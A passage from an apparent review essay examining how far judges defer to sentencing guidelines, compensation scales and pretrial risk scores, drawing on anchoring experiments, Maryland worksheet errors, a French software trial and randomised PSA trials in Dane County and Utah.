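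Here *b* is the judge's starting responsiveness and *a* is the strength of the effect. Suppose *b* is 0.5, *a* is 0.4, and always following the tool would lead to 20 more detentions per 100 defendants than the judge would order. Suppose also that half of the tool's scores are high-risk and a quarter prove wrong. Multiplying 20 by *J* gives the number of extra detentions per 100 cases with a score.

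| Model | Scores in half her cases | Scores in all her cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | *J* = 0.70, 14 extra | *J* = 0.90, 18 extra |
| Capacity constraint | *J* = 0.40, 8 extra | *J* = 0.30, 6 extra |
| Low trust | *J* = 0.45, 9 extra | *J* = 0.40, 8 extra |

A trial that shows scores in half of each judge's cases will measure the effect in the middle column, but a court deciding whether to adopt the tool permanently needs to know the effect in the last column. The trial would underestimate the tool's effect in the first model and overestimate it in the other two. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the low-trust model fits bail least well, because a judge never learns whether the score was right about someone she detained.

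They applied the models to data from the Dane County trial, in which a single judge saw the assessment in even-numbered cases only. Dividing the same cases among simulated judges with different exposure to the assessment changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how much the design could matter if judges behave as the models assume, but not whether they do. They also used the real judge's decisions as the simulated judges' unaided decisions, although the real judge had seen the assessment before making half of them.

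The researchers who ran the trial had looked for such spillovers and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected this kind. The test reshuffled the order of the cases, but the judge still saw scores in half of them in every ordering, and in these models *J* soon settles at a level that depends on the share of cases with scores.

Their remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. This would not work with only two judges, since one may be stricter than the other. The experiment needs a court with many judges, some of whom must agree to work without the tool throughout.

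## Do judges follow guidelines, compensation tables and case-law statistics?

Judges were given figures to consider long before software produced them. Prosecutors demand a sentence, claimants demand a sum, and in many countries official tables provide a suggested range. In experiments, even a meaningless number changes the sentences that legal professionals choose. In real courts, the evidence suggests that official ranges influence only some kinds of case. When French judges tried case-law software in 2017, they hardly used it.

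### Sentences and loaded dice

Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reviews experiments that she ran with Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and others on German legal professionals. Legal experts helped them write realistic case files, with witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant parts of the penal code. Experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison, and their decisions in a rape case ranged from acquittal to five and a half years.

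The best-known of these experiments come from Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one, 39 judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Participants were told that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They first said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. Those who had seen nine months gave longer sentences than those who had seen three.

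Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had 52 junior lawyers produce it themselves. Each threw a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine, and wrote the result on the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who threw nine gave an average sentence of about 7.8 months, compared with about 5.3 for those who threw three. Yet 79 per cent of them described the number as irrelevant to their decision. The experienced professionals took part only in the version with the printed number, although popular retellings often have experienced judges throwing the dice.

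Other experiments used numbers that a judge might hear in practice. A journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. A spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes another experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered his demand for 12 months. The difference in sentences was about a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

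According to Englich, the experienced judges gave sentences as biased as those of the junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling more certain of them. That is a problem for anyone who relies on judges to notice when a figure on a screen has influenced them.

The sentences in these experiments were hypothetical, no defence lawyer challenged the number, and many of the samples were tiny. The three experiments in the series with the computer science student had 19, 44 and 16 participants, and the result of the smallest is compatible with no effect. The spectator's shout had a large effect in one comparison and very little in another. The effect is in the same direction across the series, but no single experiment gives a reliable estimate of how many months a number adds to a sentence.

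### How a number enters the judgment

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. The oldest explanation, *insufficient adjustment*, is that people start from the number and move away from it, but stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Englich thinks this can explain at most the effect of clearly unacceptable numbers, since people have no reason to adjust a number that already looks plausible.

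She also discusses *selective accessibility*. To decide whether nine months is right, a judge looks for facts that would make it right, such as the woman's eleven earlier thefts. Those facts are still fresh in her mind when she chooses the sentence. Similarly, the judge who was inclined to award 12,000 euros might think of the claimant's quick return to work after learning that the average is 8,000. Her written reasons would then be sincere.

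Under a rival explanation, *scale distortion*, the judge thinks the injury is as serious as before, but 12,000 looks like a lot of money to her after she has seen 8,000. This is plausible because people often agree on how badly someone has behaved but disagree on how much that person should pay. If the explanation is right, judges should be easier to sway on damages, which often have no upper limit, than on prison terms that the law confines to a fixed range.

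More innocently, people may treat the number as a hint. A prosecutor who demands nine months presumably has a reason, so a judge can learn something from the demand. The dice experiment shows that anchoring doesn't need such a hint, but hints may still matter in court. A compensation table or an average gives the judge information, and may also anchor her as the dice did.

### Twenty-nine studies together

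*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 results from 29 experiments with 8,549 participants. Participants who saw a number moved towards it by an average of 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with participants who saw none. The gap between those who saw a high number and those who saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations.

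Suppose awards for the same injury have a standard deviation of 4,000 euros. An effect of 0.58 standard deviations would then change the average award by about 2,300 euros. That is a substantial change, but it would not mean that judges generally conform to the number they have seen, because awards would still vary widely around the new average and many would be far from that number.

It is also uncertain how well the average applies to judges. Three quarters of the participants were laypeople, mostly playing jurors, and the 2,177 "professionals" included 244 law students. The analysis found preliminary signs that legal expertise changes the strength of the effect, although Englich's experiments found that experience made no difference. The results varied much more than chance would explain. In three comparisons from a study of international arbitrators, the gap between high and low numbers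 ranged from almost nothing (0.03) to 1.75. There were also signs of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find no effect go unpublished, so the true averages may be lower.

The effect also varies with the type of case and the other numbers in it. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes the analysis as finding somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. A defendant who answers with a low number can reduce the effect of the claimant's demand but can't cancel it. Legal limits on damages can also act as anchors. Englich cites an experiment in which a limit raised awards, and another in which a high limit on punitive damages made awards larger and more varied. So the upper end of an official range may raise awards even though lawmakers meant it only to restrain them.

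A later and much larger analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results from all fields. The average effect is large (0.825) and remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect shrinks or disappears when people see a number without being asked to compare anything with it. Participants in the German shoplifting experiments had to make such a comparison before they chose a sentence. This suggests that an average somewhere in a long file may have little influence on a judge, while a program that asks her to confirm 8,000 euros or explain her departure could have much more. None of these experiments tested such a program.

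### Arithmetic errors in Maryland

Englich reports that judges' sentences also closely follow prosecutors' demands in real court files. But this may be because both have read the same file and usually want a longer sentence for a worse crime. According to Capital News Service's *States judges follow sentencing guidelines in 75 of cases* (2006), judges in Maryland followed the state's sentencing guidelines in 75 per cent of cases, above the official goal of 65 per cent. Here too, the judges might have passed many of the same sentences without any guidelines.

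In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used arithmetic errors to distinguish judges being influenced by a recommended sentence from judges simply agreeing with it. In Maryland, someone calculates the recommendation on a worksheet that scores the offence and the offender's record, and about one recommendation in ten was wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. Such an error changes the recommendation the judge sees without changing anything about the crime.

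Suppose two burglars have identical offences and records. The correct guideline range for both is two to four years, but a worksheet error gives the second burglar three to five. If judges just happen to agree with the guidelines, both men should get the same sentence. If the second man's sentence is longer, the error probably lengthened it.

The results depended on the type of crime. In a 2011 working-paper version, the researchers report that for drug offences the direct effect of the recommendation was about half as large as its overall association with sentences. For example, if each extra year in a correct recommendation went with eight extra months in the sentence, an extra year added by mistake would go with about four. On this estimate, roughly half of the guidelines' apparent influence on drug sentences was real, and the rest reflected judges independently agreeing with the recommendation.

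For violent offences, errors that made the recommendation too high had about the same half-sized effect, but judges responded more strongly to errors that made it too low. This fits poorly with the earlier model of blame, which predicts that judges will question a low number more readily than a high one.

For property offences, the researchers found no direct effect. They suggest that judges see so many thefts and burglaries that they don't need the worksheet to decide on a sentence. If they are right, familiarity with a particular type of case protects a judge against such effects better than seniority does. That could also explain why experience made no difference in the German experiments. A judge with 13 years on the bench may seldom have sentenced a twelfth-time shoplifter, while a Maryland judge may sentence burglars every week.

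This is the closest thing to a natural test of the moutonnier claim, which it partly supports. Incorrect advisory numbers changed real sentences, though by less than one would expect from the follow rate alone. This doesn't show that the judges suppressed a better judgment of their own. They had no reason to suspect the arithmetic, and a judge who gives weight to what she believes is the correct official range is using the guidelines as intended, though she may have been wrong not to check the calculation.

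The test also works only if the errors were accidental. Someone who wanted a severe sentence could have miscounted on purpose, and the sentence might then have been severe for reasons other than the error. The errors may also have affected sentences through plea bargaining rather than through the judge's own reasoning. Capital News Service reports that Maryland judges cited plea agreements as their leading reason for sentencing below the guidelines, so lawyers were settling some sentences. If they bargained from a faulty worksheet, the error could have affected the sentence before the judge considered it.

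The same news report includes a complaint that judges gave no reasons in 60 per cent of the cases where they departed from the guidelines. The effort of giving reasons can't have done much to deter those judges from departing. Without their reasons, the sentencing commission also has little idea why its guidelines failed to persuade them.

People can also formally follow a guideline while avoiding its effect. *Les barèmes, outils d'aide à la décision* (Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues, 2021) describes Taha's study of American federal cases. Guilty pleas became more common after sentencing guidelines were introduced, which surprised theorists who had expected defendants to bargain less once they could foresee the sentence. Taha's explanation was that prosecutors had begun to reduce charges in advance so that defendants fell in a milder part of the table. The judge could then sentence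 within the range, and the case would count as following the guideline, although the prosecutor had chosen the range to suit the bargain.

### The scales that French judges already use

French judges use more of these tools than one would expect from the debate about software. In 2019 Isabelle Sayn and her colleagues counted 219 decision aids in French courts, without claiming to have found them all. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues explain that these range from strict rules to informal habits. A government ordinance of September 2017 sets a minimum and a maximum that employment tribunals must follow when they award compensation for unfair dismissal. Other scales create a presumption that a judge can set aside if she gives reasons. Others are purely advisory, and some have no legal basis beyond their use in the profession.

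The form also varies. A scale may suggest a single amount, a minimum, a maximum or a range. Some tools don't produce an amount at all. For example, one set of guidelines on drug possession suggests responses ranging from a simple warning to police custody followed by an immediate trial, depending on the type and quantity of the drug, the suspect's age and any earlier offences.

Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues also distinguish *constructed* scales from *observed* ones. People who construct a scale choose a few criteria and justify the amounts on legal, economic or demographic grounds, all of which others can dispute. An observed scale uses statistics to reproduce what courts have awarded in the past, without further justification. Software that displays the average of past awards is an observed scale that is easier to search, so the concern about the moutonnier effect applies to both.

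In one set of interviews, several judges insisted on calling the child-support scale a "reference table" because *barème* sounded compulsory. Their insistence shows how much they wanted such tools to remain advisory.

They had also made some of the tools themselves. Licoppe and Dumoulin describe a spreadsheet at one court of appeal that estimates compensation for unfair dismissal from an employee's age and length of service. One judge built it, and his colleagues reworked it to make their decisions reasonably consistent. A national reference document for bodily injuries began similarly. A judge who had worked at the national school for judges organised a working group from several courts, and the school now teaches the document.

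Such judges may follow a scale because they want the consistency it brings. One told the researchers that judges had used scales for years and hadn't waited for software companies before trying to harmonise their decisions. Yet judges could fiercely defend their independence over much smaller matters. When one judge wrote templates for routine rulings, some colleagues objected even to the order of the paragraphs. Judges were also indignant when the ministry tried to standardise vocabulary, including the word for a car.

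Publication sharpened the conflict. Around 2008 to 2010, some presiding judges opposed giving lawyers the bodily-injury document, because a judge would be "locked into" her tool. In terms of the earlier model of blame, they expected publication to increase the blame a judge would face for not applying it. A judge can quietly ignore a spreadsheet that only her colleagues have seen, but once both lawyers have it, one of them will ask why she awarded less. The courts eventually published the document, mainly because they hoped it would help people settle without a trial.

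Counting the scales in use does not show how often judges depart from them, whether awards became more alike, or whether any greater similarity improved the law as a whole.

### The French software trial of 2017

In the 2017 trial, judges at two courts of appeal tested one of the new products on civil cases for about three months. The software came from a company that Licoppe and Dumoulin call PréviCompute. They interviewed four judges at one of the courts, half of those who had taken part, and spoke twice to the company's project lead.

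At the start, one judge greeted the project lead by saying, in effect, that the nightmare had arrived. Many judges had computer systems so old that they saw only a degraded version of the program, and some visitors from other courts couldn't connect to the wifi. The project lead had hoped for a lively group session like those he held with private firms, but the judges worked alone, as they usually do.

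All four interviewed judges tried the software a few times and then lost interest. They said that it returned too many irrelevant results and didn't let them search properly by the criteria that mattered to them. So none of them showed the moutonnier effect, but they stopped using the software because it wasn't very useful rather than to resist its influence.

According to the project lead, several judges looked up their own past decisions and compared themselves with the average before they gave up using the software. One checked a colleague's figures and nudged her, saying she had already told the colleague she was below average. All the judges interviewed raised this use of the software and said it would make them answerable for their decisions to one another and to lawyers, companies and the public.

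This produces conformity in a different way from the 12,000-euro example. A judge who learns that she usually awards less than her colleagues may become more generous in all her later cases, without consulting the program in any of them. Comparing cases with and without a figure on the screen would not reveal this spillover.

The four judges didn't agree about the danger. One welcomed the statistics for sums that are very hard to justify, such as compensation for the death of a close relative, where large differences between courts look especially unfair. Another stressed that the software was only an aid and that a judge mustn't be "lazy" with it. One thought that appeal judges, who specialise, could resist the figures more easily than first-instance judges, who handle many kinds of dispute. A first-instance judge admitted seeing a temptation but played it down as one of many that judges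 face. The remark about specialists is only an opinion, but the Maryland results for property offences are consistent with it.

The judges also expected the software to help lawyers settle routine disputes. Courts would then see more of the unusual cases, in which an average is least helpful. Departures could become more frequent even if judges were no more willing to depart from the average. But predictable rulings may not lead to more settlements. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues describe a theoretical model of child support by Deffains and Langlais in which uncertainty makes cautious or pessimistic parents settle, so a binding scale leads to fewer agreements than an advisory one.

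Four volunteers at one court can't tell us how French judges generally respond to such software. Three of the four mentioned curiosity or a personal interest in the technology, and the researchers thought they had probably reached the more involved half of the participants. The interviews took place at the end of the trial or after it, and nobody recorded what the judges would have decided without the figures. Even judges who answered carefully and honestly might not have noticed the effect, since most of the junior lawyers who threw the dice thought the number was irrelevant, yet it influenced their sentences. The trial does show that judges may ignore a poor tool, but we can't infer from it how they would respond to a good one.

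### An irrelevant number and an official range

The dice roll had no bearing on the shoplifter's case, so any months it added to the sentence were an error. An official range, by contrast, may draw on the experience of people who have seen thousands of cases, and it gives a judge some assurance that a similar offender in the next courtroom will get a similar sentence.

The judge who moved from 12 months to 18 after seeing the number 24 made a mistake if the number gave her no good reason to change the sentence, as when it came from a pair of dice. But a number from a sentencing commission may have led her to conclude that her first idea was too lenient, or that equal treatment matters more than her personal view.

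Bystranowski and colleagues predicted that a relevant number would have a stronger influence than an irrelevant one, but individual experiments have given mixed results. In one by Glöckner and Englich, the gap between the effects of high and low numbers was twice as large when the number was relevant (1.49 standard deviations, against 0.74). In another, relevance made little difference. Each comparison involved only 30 or 44 people, so neither result is conclusive. They do suggest that even when a judge has good reason to respect a number, some of its influence may be unrelated to that reason.

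## Do judges follow risk scores in real courts?

The best evidence on deference in real courts comes from risk scores, because courts in two American states have let researchers show judges a score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others. In both states, decisions matched the tool's recommendation about six percentage points more often when the judge could see it. But judges who saw the recommendation still rejected it in about a quarter of cases in one state and half in the other. Most of the remaining evidence comes from ordinary court records, which are harder to interpret.

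### What the printout contains

Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American judges use shortly after an arrest to decide whether someone must put up money to leave jail before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development and helped fund the research on it. The tool uses the person's age and eight items from their criminal record. A formula turns these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The tool does not use race or gender.

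The formula is the same everywhere, but each place uses its own grid to turn the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a *signature bond*, which releases people on a signed promise to return, and *cash bail*, which releases them only after they deposit money with the court. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the past convictions and missed hearings they are based on. So if she sets cash bail for a man who missed two hearings last year, she may be responding to his score or to the missed hearings themselves, which she might not have known about without the printout.

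### Three to seven minutes in Dane County

In Dane County a court commissioner makes this decision, and one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings in the trial. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that his hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes and that he dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. He had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each address him. His workload made the trial a good place to observe whether busy officials rely on risk scores.

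From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. The first analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that the printout had little overall effect on the court's decisions. The court gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 people in the group with the printout and to 705 of the 943 in the group without it.

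The totals are so similar because two changes cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the court imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the court agreed in 85 per cent of cases without the printout and 89 per cent with it. Some people therefore had to find money instead of signing a bond, while about as many no longer had to pay.

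Together, these changes raised the share of decisions that matched the tool from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2.0 points for this 5.6-point gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 9.5 points. Seeing the recommendation reduced the court's disagreements with the tool from about 30 cases in 100 to about 25, a net drop of a little under one in five.

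Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review reports that judges who had the tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. In the trial's own figures, 70 per cent is the share of decisions that matched the recommendations when judges did not have them. The error matters because a 70 per cent match rate in both groups would show no sign of deference.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the court's error rate, which counts both releasing people who then got into trouble and demanding cash from people who would have behaved well. This doesn't show that the commissioner ignored the risk scores. If he deferred to them by changing six decisions, three for the better and three for the worse, his error rate would stay the same.

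The printout may also have affected men and women differently. Signature bonds went to 79 per cent of women without the printout and 84 per cent with it, while for men the rate fell from 74 to 72 per cent. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it can't be much more than that with only about 200 women in each group.

### What changed the commissioner's mind?

Hanson told the researchers that he began with the score for missing court and the missed hearings behind it. He next checked whether the person already had a case pending, which the prosecutor didn't always know, and then looked at the score for new arrests. He paid less attention to the recommendation, because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards that people might not have had enough time to prepare for. He also paid little attention to the warning about violence, which he thought was too crude.

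Yet people with that warning were noticeably less likely to receive a signature bond when he had the printout. Greiner and colleagues suggest that someone with the warning probably has a long criminal record, which the printout sets out more clearly than the usual papers do. If so, Hanson was acting on facts in the record, which isn't what critics mean by following the herd. But the scores may also have influenced him without his realizing it, as the loaded dice influenced the junior lawyers. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the printout always gave the commissioner the record and the scores together. Separating them would have required a third group of cases in which he received the record but no scores.

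The trial gives a rough idea of how often the printout led to cash bail. When the judge had the printout, he and the tool agreed on cash bail 173 times. Judging by the cases without the printout, they would have agreed in about 145 of those cases anyway, so the printout may explain roughly 28, though nobody can say which ones.

The trial may have underestimated the printout's influence. Hanson said that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing what the scores would have been in cases without a printout. If he acted on a correct guess, the tool would have influenced a case meant to be free of it, making the two groups look more alike. He could only partly reproduce the scores, though, because the staff who calculated them had more time and better databases.

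Some of the measured effect may have come from other people in the courtroom. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also received the printout, usually minutes before the hearings began. Hanson often encouraged them to refer to it or explain why they wanted something different, and if nobody mentioned it, a member of staff frequently did. He usually granted a signature bond once the prosecutor agreed to one, so a printout that persuaded the prosecutor could change the outcome without changing Hanson's view of the case.

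When the commissioner rejected the recommendation, he did so in front of people holding a copy of it, which is close to the situation the French judges feared when lawyers asked for their compensation tables. He still rejected it in about a quarter of cases. Yet he said of the tool, "It's the best tool I have," and told the researchers he would be astonished if it had no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or time in jail.

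### The full thirty months

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across the whole trial, 28 per cent of cases with the printout led to a new arrest or citation before the original case ended, compared with 27 per cent of cases without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness showed no significant difference either.

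The decisions did change, though, in the direction the tool recommended. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, which counts as high, 58 per cent received a signature bond when the court had no printout and 45 per cent when it had one. Most of the difference came from people who had to deposit up to 500 dollars instead. Of every 100 people with this score, 55 had to find cash when the court had the printout, and on balance 13 of them, or nearly a quarter, would not have had to without it. This is much larger than the average effect, and it could easily keep a high-scoring defendant with no savings in jail.

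Danser and colleagues offer two guesses about why these changes had no visible benefit. The tool seems to have distinguished poorly between risky and safe people in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail itself also seems to have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would have behaved differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, the rates of crime and missed hearings would have been much the same whether the commissioner followed every recommendation or none, so we can learn very little from those rates about how far he deferred to the tool.

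In the interim report, bail amounts also varied less when the printout was available, which bears on the fear of uniformity. The standard deviation was about 43,000 dollars with the printout and 60,000 without it. Greiner and colleagues call this a strong effect, equivalent to halving the variance. Average bail, counting signature bonds as zero, was also lower with the printout, at about 4,000 dollars instead of 5,600, though chance could explain that gap. Both differences may depend on a few extreme cases. The highest bail in the data was a million dollars, and one such case would account for about a quarter of the variance in the group without the printout.

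### Paper files in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. Unlike in the first trial, there was no hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer could speak. The judge logged into a computer system, read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and could search the defendant's criminal history before entering a decision. In a random half of cases, the judge also had the PSA.

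The table compares the two trials, using the counts and percentages that the researchers published. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| Share of decisions that matched the tool | Dane County, without printout | Dane County, with printout | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Tool recommended release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
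| Tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

In both Dane County and Utah, the overall gap in agreement with the tool between aided and unaided decisions is about six points. Dane County's commissioner followed the tool 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in Utah, but nearly all of that difference was already present in unaided decisions. The higher follow rate is therefore little evidence that the commissioner was more deferential.

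In Utah the PSA only made judges more lenient. They released 24 per cent of people when they had the PSA and 18 per cent when they didn't, and they were no more likely to demand cash when it recommended doing so. One plausible reason is that the arresting officer had written almost everything else in the file and no defence lawyer was there to speak, so a low score may have been the only information the judge saw in the defendant's favour.

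Neither trial consistently supports the model of blame, which predicts that judges will override low scores more readily than high ones. Utah's judges rejected about seven in ten recommendations to release, but Dane County's commissioner rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail and only about one in nine of those for release. In both places, most of this disagreement was also present in cases decided without the tool. It probably reflects the difference between where each local grid draws the line between release and bail and where local judges would draw it.

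### Two studies of sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The tool scores an offender's risk of reoffending and recommends an alternative such as probation if the score is low. A judge who follows that recommendation can be blamed if the offender commits another crime. Fear of blame therefore discourages judges from following the recommendation, although it may encourage them to follow calculated outcomes in other settings.

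Not surprisingly, then, judges departed often. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that an offender's age, marital status and employment helped predict these departures, and that all three were associated with more lenient sentences. Race also predicted departures, with longer sentences for Black offenders. Judges evidently responded to offenders' personal characteristics as well as to the score, and some of those responses are hard to defend.

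Stevenson and Doleac also found that the tool's influence declined over the years, although critics of automation had expected judges to become more dependent on it. This may be because judges hear about the offenders they spared who commit another crime but not about those they imprisoned needlessly, which makes the tool's lenient recommendations look worse than they are. That explanation is a conjecture, and judges may just have lost interest in the tool.

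Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study that appears to provide contrary evidence. Yi-Jen Ho and his colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. They found that the AI recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Jail terms for offenders with such a recommendation fell by nearly a month on average.

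Recommendations can have a marked effect on judges' decisions even when judges often depart from them. In an invented example, judges give probation to 50 out of 100 low-risk offenders when they see no recommendation, and to 58 out of 100 when they see a recommendation for probation. The recommendation has raised the use of probation by 16 per cent, but judges have still departed from it in 42 cases out of 100. Researchers could accurately describe these judges as either strongly influenced or stubborn.

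The size of the measured effect also depends on which offenders a study includes. If only a third of all offenders score low enough for a recommendation, a change of nine percentage points among them becomes three when averaged over everyone. If the tool's influence did fade, a study that relies more on the early years will find a larger effect than one that follows judges for longer. The effect also differed considerably among the three offences in Ho's study, so a different mix of crimes would produce a different average.

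These explanations are possible, but the two studies may also disagree because one of them is wrong. Low-risk offenders would probably have received shorter sentences than others even without the tool. To isolate its effect, researchers must compare them with similar offenders who didn't receive the recommendation, and the university's announcement doesn't explain how Ho's team did this. The percentages in the announcement are less secure than the results of a randomised trial.

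Two separate analyses of the same state do agree about race. Ho found that when the tool recommended probation, judges refused it disproportionately often to Black offenders, who received jail terms about a month longer than similar white offenders did. This looks like selective adherence, though judges may also have known things about these offenders that the data omit.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges always followed the tool, fewer people would be in prison and reoffending would rise slightly, whereas Ho expects both to fall. The answer depends on whether judges had good reasons for departing from the tool, and follow rates and changes in jail time don't measure this.

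### Scores that arrive with other reforms

Kentucky passed a law that made judges consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018) studied release rates there over time, and Albright (2019) studied departures by race. Neither could assign scores at random, and a law like this makes court records especially hard to interpret because judges learn the score and the legislature's wishes at the same time. If they then release more people, they may be following the score or obeying lawmakers who wanted more releases. If the change later fades, judges may have tired of the reform rather than the score. A racial gap in departures raises the same doubt as in Virginia, since a judge may have heard something that no database records.

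In Dane County, a researcher who simply compared the years before and after the PSA arrived might have wrongly credited it with less time in jail and fewer missed hearings, because the county made other changes too. About a year before the trial, it shortened the wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. Around the time the PSA arrived, it also stopped requiring drug tests of everyone on release and began texting people reminders of their court dates. The trial avoided this mistake because these changes applied to both groups.

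Most of the older evidence lacks that protection. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in a meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Use of the tools was associated with less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. A court that used to lock up 50 people out of 100 would lock up about 39 at that ratio. Reoffending was also lower, with an odds ratio of 0.85, which would reduce a rate of 30 per cent to about 27 per cent.

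Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, although 11 fewer people in jail out of every 100 would matter a lot to most courts. The figure may not be reliable, because Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt a risk tool because they already want to jail fewer people, as Dane County did, so some of the drop might have happened without the tool.

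Even a reliable figure for incarceration might not show whether judges defer to risk scores. In Dane County, the number of signature bonds was identical in the two groups, but individual decisions moved in both directions, so a meta-analysis of release rates would have recorded no effect.

### Is there really no over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges don't appear to over-rely on risk scores, and that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. They are right about the extreme version of that fear, in which judges automatically follow the tool. A commissioner who had a few minutes for each case and thought highly of the tool still rejected a quarter of its recommendations, and Utah's judges rejected half.

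They also draw stronger conclusions than their results support. They treat the unchanged error rates in Dane County as a null result for the technology's influence, but the decisions did change, and by more than chance would easily explain. Judges can also override a tool often and still rely on it too much. If a tool is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and a judge overrides it only in 25 cases where it was right, she has adopted all 30 of its errors. The evidence for a decline over time comes from one state, and from a tool whose recommendations exposed judges to blame whenever they followed them.

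The two reviewers' evidence is overwhelmingly American, and they acknowledge that their targeted searches could have missed relevant studies. They call for research that follows judges for longer.

Whether judges follow risk scores may depend more on how simple the tools are than on the country. Most risk tools now in use rely on conventional statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Hanson said that the PSA used most of the factors he considered important. He could read all nine facts on the printout, check some of them on his own computer and partly guess the scores himself. Such a tool rarely surprises an experienced judge, so she has few occasions to abandon her own view. A model that used hundreds of facts would produce scores that conflicted with her view for reasons she couldn't reconstruct. She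 might distrust those scores, or she might assume that they reflected something she had missed.

The tools also don't predict very well. A review of six American pretrial tools found that, when comparing a random defendant who got into trouble with one who didn't, they gave the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the tool. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. A judge who often overrides such a tool may be showing good sense, and she might behave quite differently with one that was right nine times out of ten.

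Risk scores also leave a judge more to decide than most other calculated outcomes do. A score is relevant to only one of the questions she must settle, whereas the program that calculates compensation produces the award itself. Once she accepts that 8,000 euros is the right award, she has nothing left to disagree with.

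## When judges depart, are they right to?

Deference to a risk score does harm only when the judge's own decision would have been better. Overriding the score in a quarter of cases is therefore reassuring only if the overrides tend to be right. In one large American city, most judges made results worse when they departed from the tool, though a minority improved on it. Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to human decision-makers.

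### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in an unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The city's own risk tool recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for new arrests, roughly 16 per cent of the total, and release for everyone else. Judges rejected 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release. The tool still influenced them, because the share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

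The law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. That gives a fairly clear standard for judging an override. But a judge may also override the tool just because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which isn't a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Suppose she releases 90 of 100 defendants. The researchers would compare her 90 with the 90 who have the lowest risk scores, whatever the tool originally recommended. If 14 per cent of her 90 commit misconduct and only 12 per cent of the lowest-scoring 90 would have, she is worse than the tool at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

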